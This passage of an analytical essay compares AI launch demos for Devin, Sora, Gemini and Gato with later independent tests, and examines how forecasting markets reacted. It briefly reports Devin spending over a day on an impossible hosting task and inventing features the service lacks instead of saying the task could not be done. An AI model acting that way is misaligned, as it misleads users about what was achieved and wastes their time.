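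80 Level also reports that Devansh, an AI researcher, noticed the words "road damage" in the on-screen search box, so Cognition had looked for a particular kind of job. The article acknowledges that companies commonly choose examples for promotional videos. The choice mattered more here because Cognition had presented Devin as able to take on freelance work in general.

Brown did not think the recording was fake. Tangermann, in *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, quotes him calling what Devin did "kind of impressive". But he said the company lied when it stated that viewers could watch Devin get paid for doing work. Some programmers defended Cognition's engineers because the claim was in the video's description, not the recording, and whoever wrote the description may not have consulted them. Others complained that Cognition had not replied to Brown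 despite having every opportunity to.

The video still supported the claim that Devin could take unfamiliar code, get it running and produce a report without a person writing any of the program, but not the claim that it had completed a freelance job. Brown could show this within weeks because the job advertisement and the code were public. He would have had much more trouble checking a task that Cognition had made up.

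### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Cognition made Devin generally available on 10 December 2024, at $500 a month for engineering teams. The best-known independent trial appeared a month later. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) gave Devin 20 tasks from their work at Answer.AI, a research laboratory, and described the result of each in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*.

| Kind of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
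|---|---|---|---|
| Building something new | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

In its first task, Devin copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human involvement, and guided the user through Google's menus to set up access. It also built a tool for checking Jupiter and Saturn's past positions, for a user who gave all his instructions by phone. The third success was a set of notes on making a chatbot. Their code was not entirely correct, but the user had only wanted the general idea.

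Devin often took a long time to fail. It got stuck trying to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar and eventually stopped. Asked to make a colour theme for a website, it produced a page that looked right, but the colours came from the default theme and Devin's theme had no effect. One member of the team spent several hours trying to get a feature out of Devin, gave up, and wrote it in about 90 minutes.

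The inconclusive results partly reflect the team's generosity. In one task, the team had asked Devin to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service, Railway, does not allow. Devin spent more than a day on it and invented features that Railway does not have. The team could hardly blame Devin for failing at an impossible task, but a competent engineer would have said that it was impossible. How the three inconclusive results are treated makes little difference, since the success rate is 15% if they count as failures and 18% if they are left out.

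The team's two early tasks both succeeded, but only one of the other 18 did. A review written after the first afternoon would have read like the endorsements that Cognition reposted. The team also couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work, so they couldn't give Devin only the tasks it would do well.

The 15% success rate is close to the 13.86% that Cognition had published ten months earlier. The match is partly luck, since three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, the tasks were quite different, and Cognition had changed Devin in the meantime. Still, someone who had ignored the videos in March 2024 and assumed that Devin would do about one real task in seven would have predicted this trial well.

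The trial was small, the testers graded their own tasks, Devin attempted each task once, and no other system attempted the same list. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, two programming tools that the laboratory uses, and Husain said that Devin struggled with the team's internal tools even with plenty of documentation and examples. A company with more conventional software might have had better results, but many companies have unusual tools of their own that new employees have to learn.

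### Was the first impression wrong or early?

Devin improved in 2025, and its users got better at choosing work for it. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), by an engineer at Liquid AI who had at first found Devin disappointing, explains why the company kept its subscription. The main lesson is to expect Devin to complete 30–50% of a task.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides much better data on what happened to the code that Devin submitted. It covers 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that its maintainers can accept ("merge") or reject. All came from fairly popular public projects and had a comment from someone other than their creator. Between December 2024 and July 2025, maintainers merged 61.6% of Devin's 2,252 pull requests. Devin's merge rate rose from roughly 60% to 80%, and it was the only one of five AI agents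 to improve steadily, even though a growing share of its pull requests were for new features, which maintainers accept less often than simpler changes.

But Devin trailed competitors. OpenAI's Codex had 77.9% of its pull requests merged overall, and the gap was widest in bug fixes, where 45.6% of Devin's pull requests were merged, compared with 80.4% of Cursor's and 83.0% of Codex's. Bug fixing is close to what SWE-bench measures and to what Wu's launch post advertised. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that Devin's pull requests were the least likely of five agents' to be merged, though its merge rate rose over the period.

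Devin's 61.6% merge rate isn't directly comparable to its earlier 15% success rate on tasks. The merge rate covers only work that got far enough for someone to submit it, so it leaves out tasks like the Google Scholar one. People may also have corrected the code before merging it, and by then they had learned what to ask for. The figures show that Devin had become useful to many projects, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it could do a job from start to finish.

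By 2026, Devin was an established product. Cognition was advertising a version that splits a large task among several Devins working in parallel, and said it used Devin to build Devin. Anthropic, whose models Cognition uses, named Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US Army among Cognition's customers. Such customer lists show that organisations found Devin worth paying for, but they come from companies with a commercial interest in Devin and don't include a success rate.

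The question of how much human labour lay behind Devin's work came up again in September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, found the two prime factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit number that codebreakers had failed to factor for decades. Lu reportedly used a program that he had developed and run with Devin's help. Scientific American reported that the feat seemingly involved no AI, though there were conflicting reports. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them together, but that doesn't show how much of the work Devin did.

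The first impression from the launch videos was therefore wrong about 2024 and partly right about what followed. Viewers who expected companies to hand whole jobs to an AI engineer by the end of that year were badly wrong, and Cognition's own benchmark score gave good reason not to expect it. By the summer of 2025, however, maintainers were merging most of what such agents submitted, so it was no longer right to conclude from Brown's analysis that the agents were a marketing stunt.

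### Sora's clips

OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024, a few weeks before Devin appeared. *Creating video from text* (OpenAI, 2024) presented nearly fifty clips with their text prompts and stated that all were unmodified Sora output. Sora could generate up to a minute of video. The clips showed a woman in a leather jacket walking along a wet, neon-lit Tokyo street, woolly mammoths crossing a snowy meadow, and two pirate ships fighting inside a cup of coffee.

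OpenAI was much more open about Sora than Google had been about Gemini. It published the prompts in full and labelled five of the clips as failures. In one, a basketball goes through a hoop, which then explodes. In another, archaeologists dig up a plastic chair that changes shape as they handle it. In a third, wolf pups appear from nowhere while others are playing. OpenAI also warned that Sora could confuse left and right, and that a person might bite a cookie and leave no mark on it.

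A forecaster can learn from these admissions what kinds of mistake to expect, but not how often they occur. Five failures among nearly fifty clips do not imply a failure rate of one in ten, because OpenAI chose which failures and successes to show. The company didn't say how many videos it had generated for each prompt. On the day of the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, invited people on social media to suggest prompts and posted some of the results within hours. These videos were better evidence because the ideas came from the public, but Altman still decided which suggestions to use and which videos to post.

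At first, OpenAI gave access to Sora only to people testing for harmful uses and to a number of artists, designers and filmmakers. Everyone else had to wait for one of them to describe using it.

### How shy kids made "Air Head"

The most useful account came from shy kids, a small Toronto studio that made "Air Head", a film less than 90 seconds long about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. OpenAI showed it off in March 2024 as an example of what artists were doing with Sora. The following month, Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, explained to the visual-effects website fxguide how it was made.

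Sora had no way to keep a character the same across clips, so the studio described the man's clothes and the balloon in great detail in every prompt. The results still varied, and sometimes the balloon came out in the wrong colour or with a face on it. The team corrected these errors by hand with ordinary editing software, matched the colours between shots, increased the resolution, and sped up clips that looked slowed down. People also wrote the story, recorded the voice and did the editing.

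Cederberg guessed that the studio had generated about 300 times as much footage as it used, which would be around seven hours of video for a film of this length. This doesn't mean that only one clip in 300 was usable, because an editor may use three seconds of a good twenty-second clip, and directors with real cameras also throw away most of what they film. But a viewer of the launch page might have imagined typing a paragraph and receiving a finished scene, which is far from how the studio worked.

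"Air Head" is therefore evidence that a small team could make a charming short film with Sora and without a camera, but not that Sora could make one by itself. Viewers can find almost no sign of the difference in the film, because the repairs were meant to hide it.

### From release to closure

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers in December 2024, ten months after announcing it. The public version made clips of up to 20 seconds, a third of the length OpenAI had shown in February. The company warned that Sora often produced unrealistic physics and struggled with complicated actions over longer periods. Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer on YouTube who had early access, liked its landscapes and its stylised or abstract clips, but found that objects vanished when something passed in front of them and that walking people's legs swapped places.

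OpenAI had listed most of these flaws in February. A forecaster who had read the whole launch page would therefore have learned little from the reviews except that the problems were common, while one who had watched only the best clips would have had to revise her view of the product considerably.

Sora 2 followed in September 2025, with synchronised speech and sound and a social app for sharing the results. OpenAI again used a basketball to illustrate its progress. It said that earlier systems might make a missed shot jump into the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 the ball could bounce off the backboard. It admitted that the new model still made many mistakes. The basketball example was also hand-picked, but it addresses a fault that OpenAI had shown on the day it first announced Sora.

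In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora. This settles whether people would still be using Sora a year later, but it's weak evidence about the technology. A company can close a service that works because it costs too much to run or too few people pay for it. The closure doesn't prove that the 2024 clips were misleading, just as the clips didn't prove that the product would succeed.

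### Code and video

Sora's clips were stronger evidence for their existence claim than Devin's recordings were for theirs, because a clip is itself the finished product. If a viewer sees a convincing clip of a woman on a Tokyo street and accepts that nobody touched it up, she knows that Sora can make one like it. Devin's recordings show a list of steps with ticks beside them, so she has to read the client's advertisement and the files, as Brown did, to find out whether the code does what the client wanted.

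Neither system was as reliable as claimed. Devin could not do most of the jobs that engineers gave it in its first year, and Sora did not reliably follow prompts or obey the laws of physics. But a filmmaker can see within seconds that a balloon has grown a face and delete the clip, while Answer.AI's engineers sometimes needed hours or days to discover that Devin's work was useless. Husain and colleagues found trying to rescue that work more frustrating than the failures themselves. This difference is why shy kids could make a film with Sora even though they discarded nearly all its output, while Answer.AI went back to tools that let its programmers steer more.

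## How platform forecasts moved after launches and after corrections

When Google played its Duplex calls in 2018, neither Manifold nor Polymarket existed. By the time Gemini, Sora and Devin launched, forecasters had open questions relevant to each. They also reacted to Gato, a May 2022 DeepMind system that used a single neural network to chat, caption pictures, play video games and control a robot arm.

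The platforms chart each question's history, but accounts written at the time of a launch usually include one or two figures, and sometimes none. "Unknown" in the table marks a figure missing from those accounts.

| Launch | Question | Before | After the launch | After the correction | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato, May 2022 | Metaculus: when will the first "weakly general" AI appear? | 2036 (12 April) | 2028 (31 October) | No correction | October 2027 (in October 2025) |
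| Gemini, December 2023 | Manifold: will Gemini beat GPT-4? | About 80% | Unknown | About 60% (by 10 December) | Unknown; a similar market settled as "yes" in February 2025 |
| Sora, February 2024 | Manifold: a full film from a prompt by early 2028? | About 30% | About 40% | 37–40%, after the public release | 26% (April 2026) |
| Sora | Polymarket: public release by the end of 2024? | Unknown | Unknown | Does not apply | Settled as "yes" |
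| Devin, March 2024 | Manifold: will AI reach a given score on SWE-bench by 2028? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 89–99%, depending on the score (April 2025) |

Only the film market has prices from both shortly before and shortly after a launch, so it can be analyzed most closely.

### Sora and the film market

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opened the film market on Manifold in early 2023. Traders bet on whether an AI will be able, in early 2028, to turn a prompt into a high-quality film, such as his example of a 120-minute crossover between Star Trek and Star Wars. The result should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film. The system does not have to be public, as long as someone confirms it exists.

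A year later OpenAI announced Sora, and Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) that the price had jumped from about 30% to about 40%. That rise implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, the same ratio calculated earlier for a clip that is equally likely to be a maker's only attempt or the best of twenty. Traders who responded this way treated Sora's clips as mild evidence about feature films, which seems sensible for clips of a minute or less.

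Alexander argued that the clips mattered because a crude system could ask GPT-4 for a plot, expand it into a hundred-point outline, and have Sora film each point as a one-minute scene. He thought this would fail in 2024 because Sora probably couldn't produce sound or keep actors looking the same, but he believed the remaining problems called for incremental improvement. A reader who had bet heavily on "no" replied that Sora was about as good as he had expected, and that its mistakes, such as characters whose clothes and hair changed, would get far worse in a film with a large cast.

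The starting price of 30% is a doubtful baseline. Alexander wrote that the price had fallen a lot between late 2023 and early 2024 and that he didn't know why. One of his readers recalled that a single large holder had sold all their shares. If so, some of the rise after Sora may have been buyers undoing that sale, and Sora's clips would have moved the crowd by less than ten points. Google also announced Gemini 1.5 Pro the same day OpenAI announced Sora, and Gemini's ability to find a scene in a silent film was relevant to the same question. A ten-point change over a few days can't be divided among these causes.

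The price then held up for more than a year. It was between 37% and 40% when the market had about three years left to run and the public could already use Sora and see its flaws. In May 2025, shortly after Google released Veo 3, a video generator with built-in sound, the price on Manifold was 38%. One trader took the small reaction to Veo 3 as a sign of good calibration, and another replied that the evidence was far too thin to conclude that. The second trader was right, since a price also stays the same when everyone expected the news or nobody is paying attention.

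By April 2026 the price was 26%. OpenAI had announced on 24 March that it would close Sora, but the shrinking time left for a qualifying film to appear explains much of the fall, so the fall is weak evidence that the excitement of 2024 had ended. Suppose a trader at 38% in May 2025 thought a qualifying film was equally likely to appear in any remaining month. If none appeared and she learned nothing else, her forecast would have fallen to about 27% by April 2026. It would have fallen less if she expected most of the chance to come in the final months, as someone who believes in rapid progress would, so the closure may also have lowered the price. The same calculation would lower February 2024's 40% to about 29% by May 2025. The actual price was nine points higher, so traders must have seen some good news in between, or at least not sold.

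Traders disagreed about what the closure meant. An automated trader on Manifold called it a major negative signal, arguing that the company best placed to solve the problem had given up on video, and put the chance of a film at 12–15%. A human trader pointed out that OpenAI had closed a costly app and that nothing suggested it had stopped its research. Another, who had bet against the film on the news, admitted they had perhaps been hasty.

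The app reportedly closed for commercial reasons. According to *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?*, an analysis by the investment firm Activant Capital, it reportedly used $15 million of computing a day and earned $1.4 million in total. Under the market's rules, a film counts even if the public never gets the tool that made it, so the closure doesn't directly affect how the market resolves. It matters only if OpenAI also spends less on better video models, or if other companies also conclude that video generation loses too much money.

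News about AI capability was mixed in 2026. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes a film that a hobbyist made with the language models Fable and Sol and a Google video generator. The finished footage would cost $645 at list price, or $5,146 including the 45,007 seconds that went unused, so the project kept about one second in eight. The generator could make clips of only 4 to 12 seconds, and the maker still considered such tools "pretty bad". In mid-2026 FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasters, judged that the film market's question was very unlikely to resolve "yes". It noted that existing feature-length AI films relied on thousands of clips made by hand and heavy editing, and that reviewers disliked them. It thought the best chance was a system in which a language model writes the script and directs the video, voice and music tools, much as Alexander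 had imagined two years earlier.

A market about the product behaves differently. On Polymarket, 368 traders exchanged $121,000 over whether OpenAI would open Sora to the public by the end of 2024. Sign-ups through an open waiting list counted, but a closed trial did not. OpenAI released Sora that December, and yes shares ended at 99.9 cents. Someone who doubted that Sora would ever make a film could still sensibly have bought them, since a company that publishes fifty clips plainly has something to release. Prices from the last days don't show how far the February launch moved these traders.

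### Loose wording

Forecasters on the film market have to predict how Alexander will judge a film as well as what AI will be able to do. The rules require a film that is "pretty good", and Manifold's traders have set up side markets on how he'll apply them. One trader who thought the 40% price was ridiculous said the biggest risk was that Alexander would accept a film in which the characters' legs blended together. Another replied that Alexander would never do that. They also disagreed about how long the prompt could be and whether a program that strings many AI tools together would count.

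The price depends heavily on how good the film must be. Manifold also has a market on whether AI will be able to make a low-quality film in 2028, with *The Room*, a famously bad film, as the standard. That market stood at 68% in September 2024. If Sora's clips had led traders on the main market to expect Alexander to apply a lower standard, its price would have risen even though their view of AI had not changed.

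Metaculus also had a film question, which Alexander described as the same question. A reader objected that the Metaculus question required only that AI make all the pictures and sound, so a person could supply the script and edit the result. "Air Head" was already made in much this way in 2024, apart from the human voice and repairs.

Video generators have done worse in markets with stricter rules. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* required a clip indistinguishable from five seconds of real footage, and it resolved "no". An identical market with a deadline at the end of 2024 had also resolved "no", though viewers of Sora's woolly mammoths might have expected a "yes" by then.

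### Gemini and GPT-4

The Gemini figures come from an argument in the comments on Bouchard's Effective Altruism Forum post about the launch. One commenter, who thought the reaction was overblown, said that Google had released only a model weaker than GPT-4 and promised a better one. Another replied that a Manifold market on whether Gemini would beat GPT-4 had fallen from about 80% to about 60%, and said this wasn't much of an update. The first commenter thought it was a decent update.

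The price ended twenty points below where it started, which means that the launch as a whole disappointed people who had expected more. If the video had persuaded traders, the price should have risen on 6 December and dropped back when Olson's column appeared. Nobody recorded the price on the evening of the 6th, however, so it could have risen briefly.

The benchmark scores, the news that the strongest version would come later, and the correction to the video all arrived within about two days. The commenters' exchange suggests that the first two mattered more than the correction. The market's rules seemed to one commenter to come down to a set of primary-school maths problems, which he thought had almost nothing to do with which model was better. Editing a video of someone playing with cups could hardly affect the score on those problems. But a trader might have reasoned that a company willing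 to edit its video would also exaggerate its benchmark scores, so the correction can't be ruled out as an influence.

Settling such a question could take a long time. A similar Manifold market, whose rules covered only text and required results across many benchmarks, settled "yes" in February 2025, fourteen months after the launch. Its creator relied on scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which were newer than the two models traders had argued about in 2023. One trader thought Google's launch scores should have settled the market, then remembered the disputes over how Google had obtained them. On one well-known test, Google had drawn 32 reasoned answers to each question and used the consensus, while the usual method takes one answer after five worked examples. A trader who sold at 60% would have lost money if her market had also settled "yes".

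The same argument included the most direct complaint that crowds follow hype. The first commenter thought that many forecasts of advanced AI came from "vibes" and ignored what the questions asked. He criticized a Metaculus question on when the first "weakly general" AI would arrive. On 8 December 2023 the median forecast was March 2026, with 20% on 2024, 16% on 2025 and 13% on dates that had already passed without any such system. To qualify, a system must fool determined judges in a conversation, and its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, the American college entrance test. The commenter thought the chance of meeting both conditions by the end of 2025 was at most about 1%. His opponent agreed that the question was poor but thought the forecast broadly reasonable, since existing models could perhaps already do some of the tasks and the outcome depended heavily on how hard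 the judges tried.

The criticism based on the 13% figure is fair, but neglected forecasts explain the figure better than excitement about Google's video does. Those forecasts would have been there without the video, because the question is due to close in 2200 and Metaculus's rule for withdrawing old forecasts could let an abandoned one stand for eighteen years.

### Devin and a market with 26 traders

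Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* offered a separate yes-or-no bet on each of several scores. When Cognition announced Devin's score of 13.86%, the bets on 4% and 8% should both have paid out. The market's creator decided to wait a few days to make sure the result was genuine, which was sensible because Cognition had run the test itself. The creator settled the bets only about half a year after the launch, after a trader asked for the payout. The creator had also complained that Cognition used a misleading subset made up only of pull requests, until another user explained that the whole benchmark consists of them.

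The prices show how little attention the market received. In April 2025 traders gave AI a 95% chance of reaching a score of 50% and a 97% chance of reaching 60%. These prices can't both be right, because any system that reaches 60% has also reached 50%. Anyone could have bought "yes" on the lower score and "no" on the higher one for 98 mana and been guaranteed at least 100 back. Only 26 people had ever traded in the market, and none had corrected the error, so a jump of two or three points after a launch would not be meaningful.

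Even the film market, which had 3,700 traders by May 2025, moved from 37% to 35% when one person bet 1,000 mana, the amount a new user gets free. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices at random with bets that cost no more than 200 mana, and the effects were still visible two months later. A few determined buyers who had enjoyed a video could therefore shift prices lastingly in most of the site's AI markets.

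In place of prices, we have an account of how the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a careful follower of AI, weighed the launch. He wrote that he would by default assume that all demos were "supremely cherry-picked". He still took one endorsement as evidence that Devin was real, even after allowing for its source, a man he described as an enthusiast for whom everything is always great. A Bloomberg journalist's report added to his confidence. Accounts like these are the right kind of evidence to override the default, since people who have used a system have seen attempts that its maker did not pick. But they also choose which tasks to try and which to mention, and Answer.AI's three successes in twenty tasks suggest that Mowshowitz's default assumption was closer to the truth about that year's Devin.

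He remained cautious about what would follow. He wanted to use something even half as good as the demos, and he agreed with a sceptic that full automation of programming was at least three to five years away. But he mistakenly described Devin as able to do 13.8% of projects on Upwork. That figure was its score on SWE-bench, and the Upwork evidence was a single video of one job. He distrusts demonstrations on principle, so if he confused the two, casual viewers probably did too.

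The boldest forecast in the discussion under his post was based on the benchmark itself. One reader bet at even odds that some agent would pass 80% on SWE-bench within six months, and a later reply noted that his timing had been off. Another reader had immediately objected that the real ceiling was probably below 80%, because the benchmark's hidden tests often require specific names in the code that the task description doesn't give. Systematic capability evidence can therefore mislead forecasters who extrapolate from it too eagerly.

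### Gato and the "weakly general" question

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the Metaculus question that drew the complaint about vibes. It requires a single system to pass a reading test built on ambiguous pronouns and explore the rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in addition to the conversation test and the maths section of the SAT. The community's predicted date has swung widely.

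| When forecasters held this view | Median date for "weakly general" AI |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Around March 2022 | 2042 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 |
| March 2023 | Mid-2025 |
| December 2023 | March 2026 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |

In a comment under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), David Johnston said he moved his forecast on the question from 2034 to 2026 after DeepMind published Gato in May 2022. The crowd was at 2042 when he was at 2034. He wrote that his main doubt had been whether anyone would ever want to build one system that handled both language and games. Gato handled both, so he saw little remaining reason for a long delay.

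His reasoning was sound, even though an eight-year jump looks like the overreaction that sceptics of demonstrations worry about. One example is strong evidence on whether anybody would combine two abilities, however well or badly it performs. He was answering the question as Metaculus had worded it, so his update implied little about when AI would be able to do most human work. Gato also isn't a pure case of a staged demonstration, because DeepMind published measured results on many tasks.

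Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI progress, argued in the same discussion that the crowd should have moved earlier, since Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. That is a fair criticism of anyone who doubted the combination was possible, but it applies less to Johnston, whose doubt was about motive. He added that he tended to defer somewhat to the community, so each forecaster's move may not be a separate judgement.

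The largest well-documented drop in 2022 came before Gato. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on 12 April that the predicted date had moved six years earlier and suspected that recent research papers were the cause. Commenters noticed that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 within a month. The drop may therefore have come from newcomers drawn by excitement on other websites, perhaps without any existing forecaster changing their mind.

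Metaculus's weighting makes this a serious problem. If the site weighted forecasts in 2022 as it does now, the newest 70 of 354 forecasts would have carried about seven-eighths of the total weight. Some of those 70 would have been updates from existing members, so the newcomers' share was smaller, but they could still have moved the median by years on their own. The community prediction after Gato has the same weakness, because a launch attracts people it impressed and so changes who is forecasting.

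It's also hard to say when the change of mood began. In a discussion of Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, the writer Gwern looked at a chart for a stricter question about general AI. He saw the predicted dates drift later through 2021 and then start to move earlier around December, at least two months before any of the famous papers and systems of 2022. Another reader thought the data too noisy to place the turn in a particular month. In a separate discussion, a commenter recorded that the prediction on a general AI question moved from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September. Since predictions can move seven years in two months, a move of five or six years around a launch is weak evidence that the launch caused it.

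The forecast date kept moving earlier for a while after Gato. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives it as 2028 at the end of October 2022, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year before. By October 2025 the date had moved later, to October 2027. This may mean that the crowd had overweighted the advances of 2022 and 2023. But forecasters should also move the date later whenever a year passes without the event, as traders on the film market had to lower their price.

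Some forecasters did read the rules. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus forecast was October 2025, and its price was 29% in March 2025. A trader betting on "no" cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system. Four months later, Metaculus forecasters gave a one in four chance of weak AGI by 28 December 2025, so the two crowds roughly agreed.

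### Testing for excess movement

The table of launches alone can't show whether anyone overreacted, because nobody knows how strong the evidence was. Augenblick and Rabin's test avoids this problem, at least in principle, by comparing how much a forecast moved with how much its uncertainty fell.

For a rational forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. When a forecast goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)], which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). The first factor is fixed before the new evidence arrives. A rational forecaster's next forecast equals her present one on average, so the second factor averages zero, and so does the product. The product is positive when a forecast above 50% drops or one below 50% rises, so the test detects a habit of sliding back toward 50%.

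On a question that eventually resolves, uncertainty ends at zero, so total movement should average *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first forecast. A rational trader who starts at 30% should expect a total of 0.21. If she stays at 30% until the question resolves, she has a 70% chance of a movement of 0.09 (0.3²) and a 30% chance of 0.49 (0.7²), which average 0.21. The average would be the same if she changed her mind every week.

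The four readings of the film market, 30%, 40%, 38% and 26%, give a movement of 0.025. Uncertainty fell by 0.018, from 0.210 to 0.192. Movement was therefore about 40% larger than the fall in uncertainty, which seems like evidence of overreaction.

The conclusion depends on an uncertain starting price. If the large sale before Sora pushed the price down artificially and the proper starting point was 35%, five points higher, movement falls to 0.017 and the drop in uncertainty rises to 0.035. The price then moved only half as much as it should have, which reverses the conclusion.

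Even exact readings couldn't settle the matter, because the two quantities need to match only on average across many questions. Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much a single series must move before the movement counts as evidence against rationality. For a question that starts at 30%, their formula puts the limit at about 2.5 at the usual 95% standard. The film market would have to swing by ten points some 250 times to reach it. They suspect the true limit is considerably lower, about half as high for questions that start at 50%, but reaching that would still take more than a hundred such swings. Too little movement in a single series is never evidence against rationality, since a rational forecaster may approach the right answer in tiny steps.

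When several series are combined, they recommend trusting the result only if total movement is at least 3. That would take about fourteen questions starting at 30%, each followed until it settles, or about 120 records as short as this one. Gaps in the record are harmless, because a rational forecaster passes the test on any selection of dates. Random noise is a bigger problem, because it always adds movement. A random five-point move that later reverses adds 0.005, a fifth of the film market's total. In a study of lightly traded markets, such moves could easily look like overreaction by forecasters.

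A larger sample might well show an effect, although the evidence for this doesn't concern AI launches. Augenblick and Rabin found that geopolitical forecasters moved their forecasts 20% too much. Augenblick and colleagues found that prices overreact most when the outcome is far off, as it was for the film market when Sora appeared.

The Gato question can't be tested this way because its forecast is a date. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a system will arrive in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2050, and she expects to learn which next year. Her median today is 2030. Next year it will be either 2030 or 2050, with a probability-weighted average of 2038. She can therefore expect her median to be eight years later than it is today, even though she has made no mistake.

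Using the average date instead would not help. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any path of averages could come from a rational person unless we know how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Between July and August 2025, the median on the Metaculus question came forward by 13 days, while the probability of a date after 2200 rose from 1.5% to 2.3%. Even if all of that probability is placed at 2200, the rise would have pushed the average date back by more than a year. Testing for overreaction on such a question would require the crowd's full probability distribution before the launch, after it and at a later date.

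## The image-generation bet: chosen pictures against independent raters

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who opened the film market discussed above, made a bet about AI pictures that later became a Metaculus question. Alexander judged one set of the pictures first, with money and pride at stake, and then people with no stake in the bet judged the same set. The company that built the image generator chose neither the tasks nor the winning pictures, so the two verdicts differ only because the judges assessed the pictures differently.

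### The terms

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw almost any object but often applied descriptions to the wrong objects. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, he got the right shapes and colours in the wrong combinations. The model lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to work out what a sentence describes from its parts and how they fit together. Alexander expected a few months of research to solve most such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that the model failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly fixing this was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building an AI with all human abilities.

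In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalls betting an opponent $100. On 1 June 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image generator available, which Alexander could choose, and make ten images for each. He would win if one of the ten images was correct "in every particular" for at least three prompts. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

The rules therefore tested, for each of five scenes, whether the generator could produce at least one correct image. A generator with only a 10% chance of drawing each scene correctly on any attempt would still win about 77% of the time.

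### The same pictures, judged twice

Google had announced a new generator, Imagen, in May 2022 but had not released it. Alexander asked around until a Google employee got permission to run his prompts. Imagen refused to draw people, so he replaced them with robots. That September, he announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Imagen had managed three of the five scenes. PARTI, another Google system, had managed two, and it drew a third correctly on the eleventh image, one past the limit. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had managed none.

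Commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected that the llama had no bell on its tail and that the robot farmer didn't look like a farmer. One argued that the robots had also made a prompt easier, because a generator has a strong tendency to put a top hat on a man rather than a cat, and a weaker tendency to put it on a robot rather than a cat.

Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, then asked ten of its raters whether each picture matched its prompt.

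| Scene | Alexander's verdict | Verdict of Surge's raters |
|---|---|---|
| Oil painting of a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat | Correct | Correct (nine of ten approved the best picture) |
| Digital art of a child in a desert, on a llama whose tail has a bell on it | Correct | Five against five on the best picture |
| Pixel art of a farmer with a red basketball, inside a cathedral | Correct | Wrong |
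| Stained glass of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick | Wrong | Wrong |

Chen concluded that only the cat picture clearly passed. Raters who rejected the llama picture thought the object near the llama's rear wasn't a bell, or that the robot was holding it. No rater saw a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

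Another exercise helps explain how Alexander came to count three. Chen showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the guesses he published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox, a bell on the llama's tail or a farmer. Several people noticed that the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand rather than being held in it. Chen admitted that he had missed this because he knew the astronaut was supposed to be holding the fox. Someone who has read the prompt looks for each item in it and is inclined to find it, and Alexander had both written the prompts and bet on them.

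The raters also saw less progress from DALL-E 2 to Imagen than Alexander did. He had scored Imagen ahead by three to nothing. Chen had 20 raters compare the two models' pictures without telling them which model had made which. They preferred Imagen's pictures of the raven, the llama and, by a small margin, the cat, but DALL-E 2's pictures of the fox and the farmer.

These ratings also have weaknesses. Chen thought Alexander might have sharper copies that showed the lipstick, so the raters probably worked from the pictures on the blog. Alexander had posted only four of the ten pictures for each prompt, though he always included the best. Surge sells this kind of rating to AI companies, and its article was also an advertisement, so it had a reason to look rigorous but not to favour either side of the bet.

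Alexander withdrew his claim, writing that most people saw one or two matches where he had seen three. He also apologised to Vitor and added the episode to his public list of mistakes. Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen*, a page from an archive of the blog, preserves his notice.

### Google's part, and the objection to five questions

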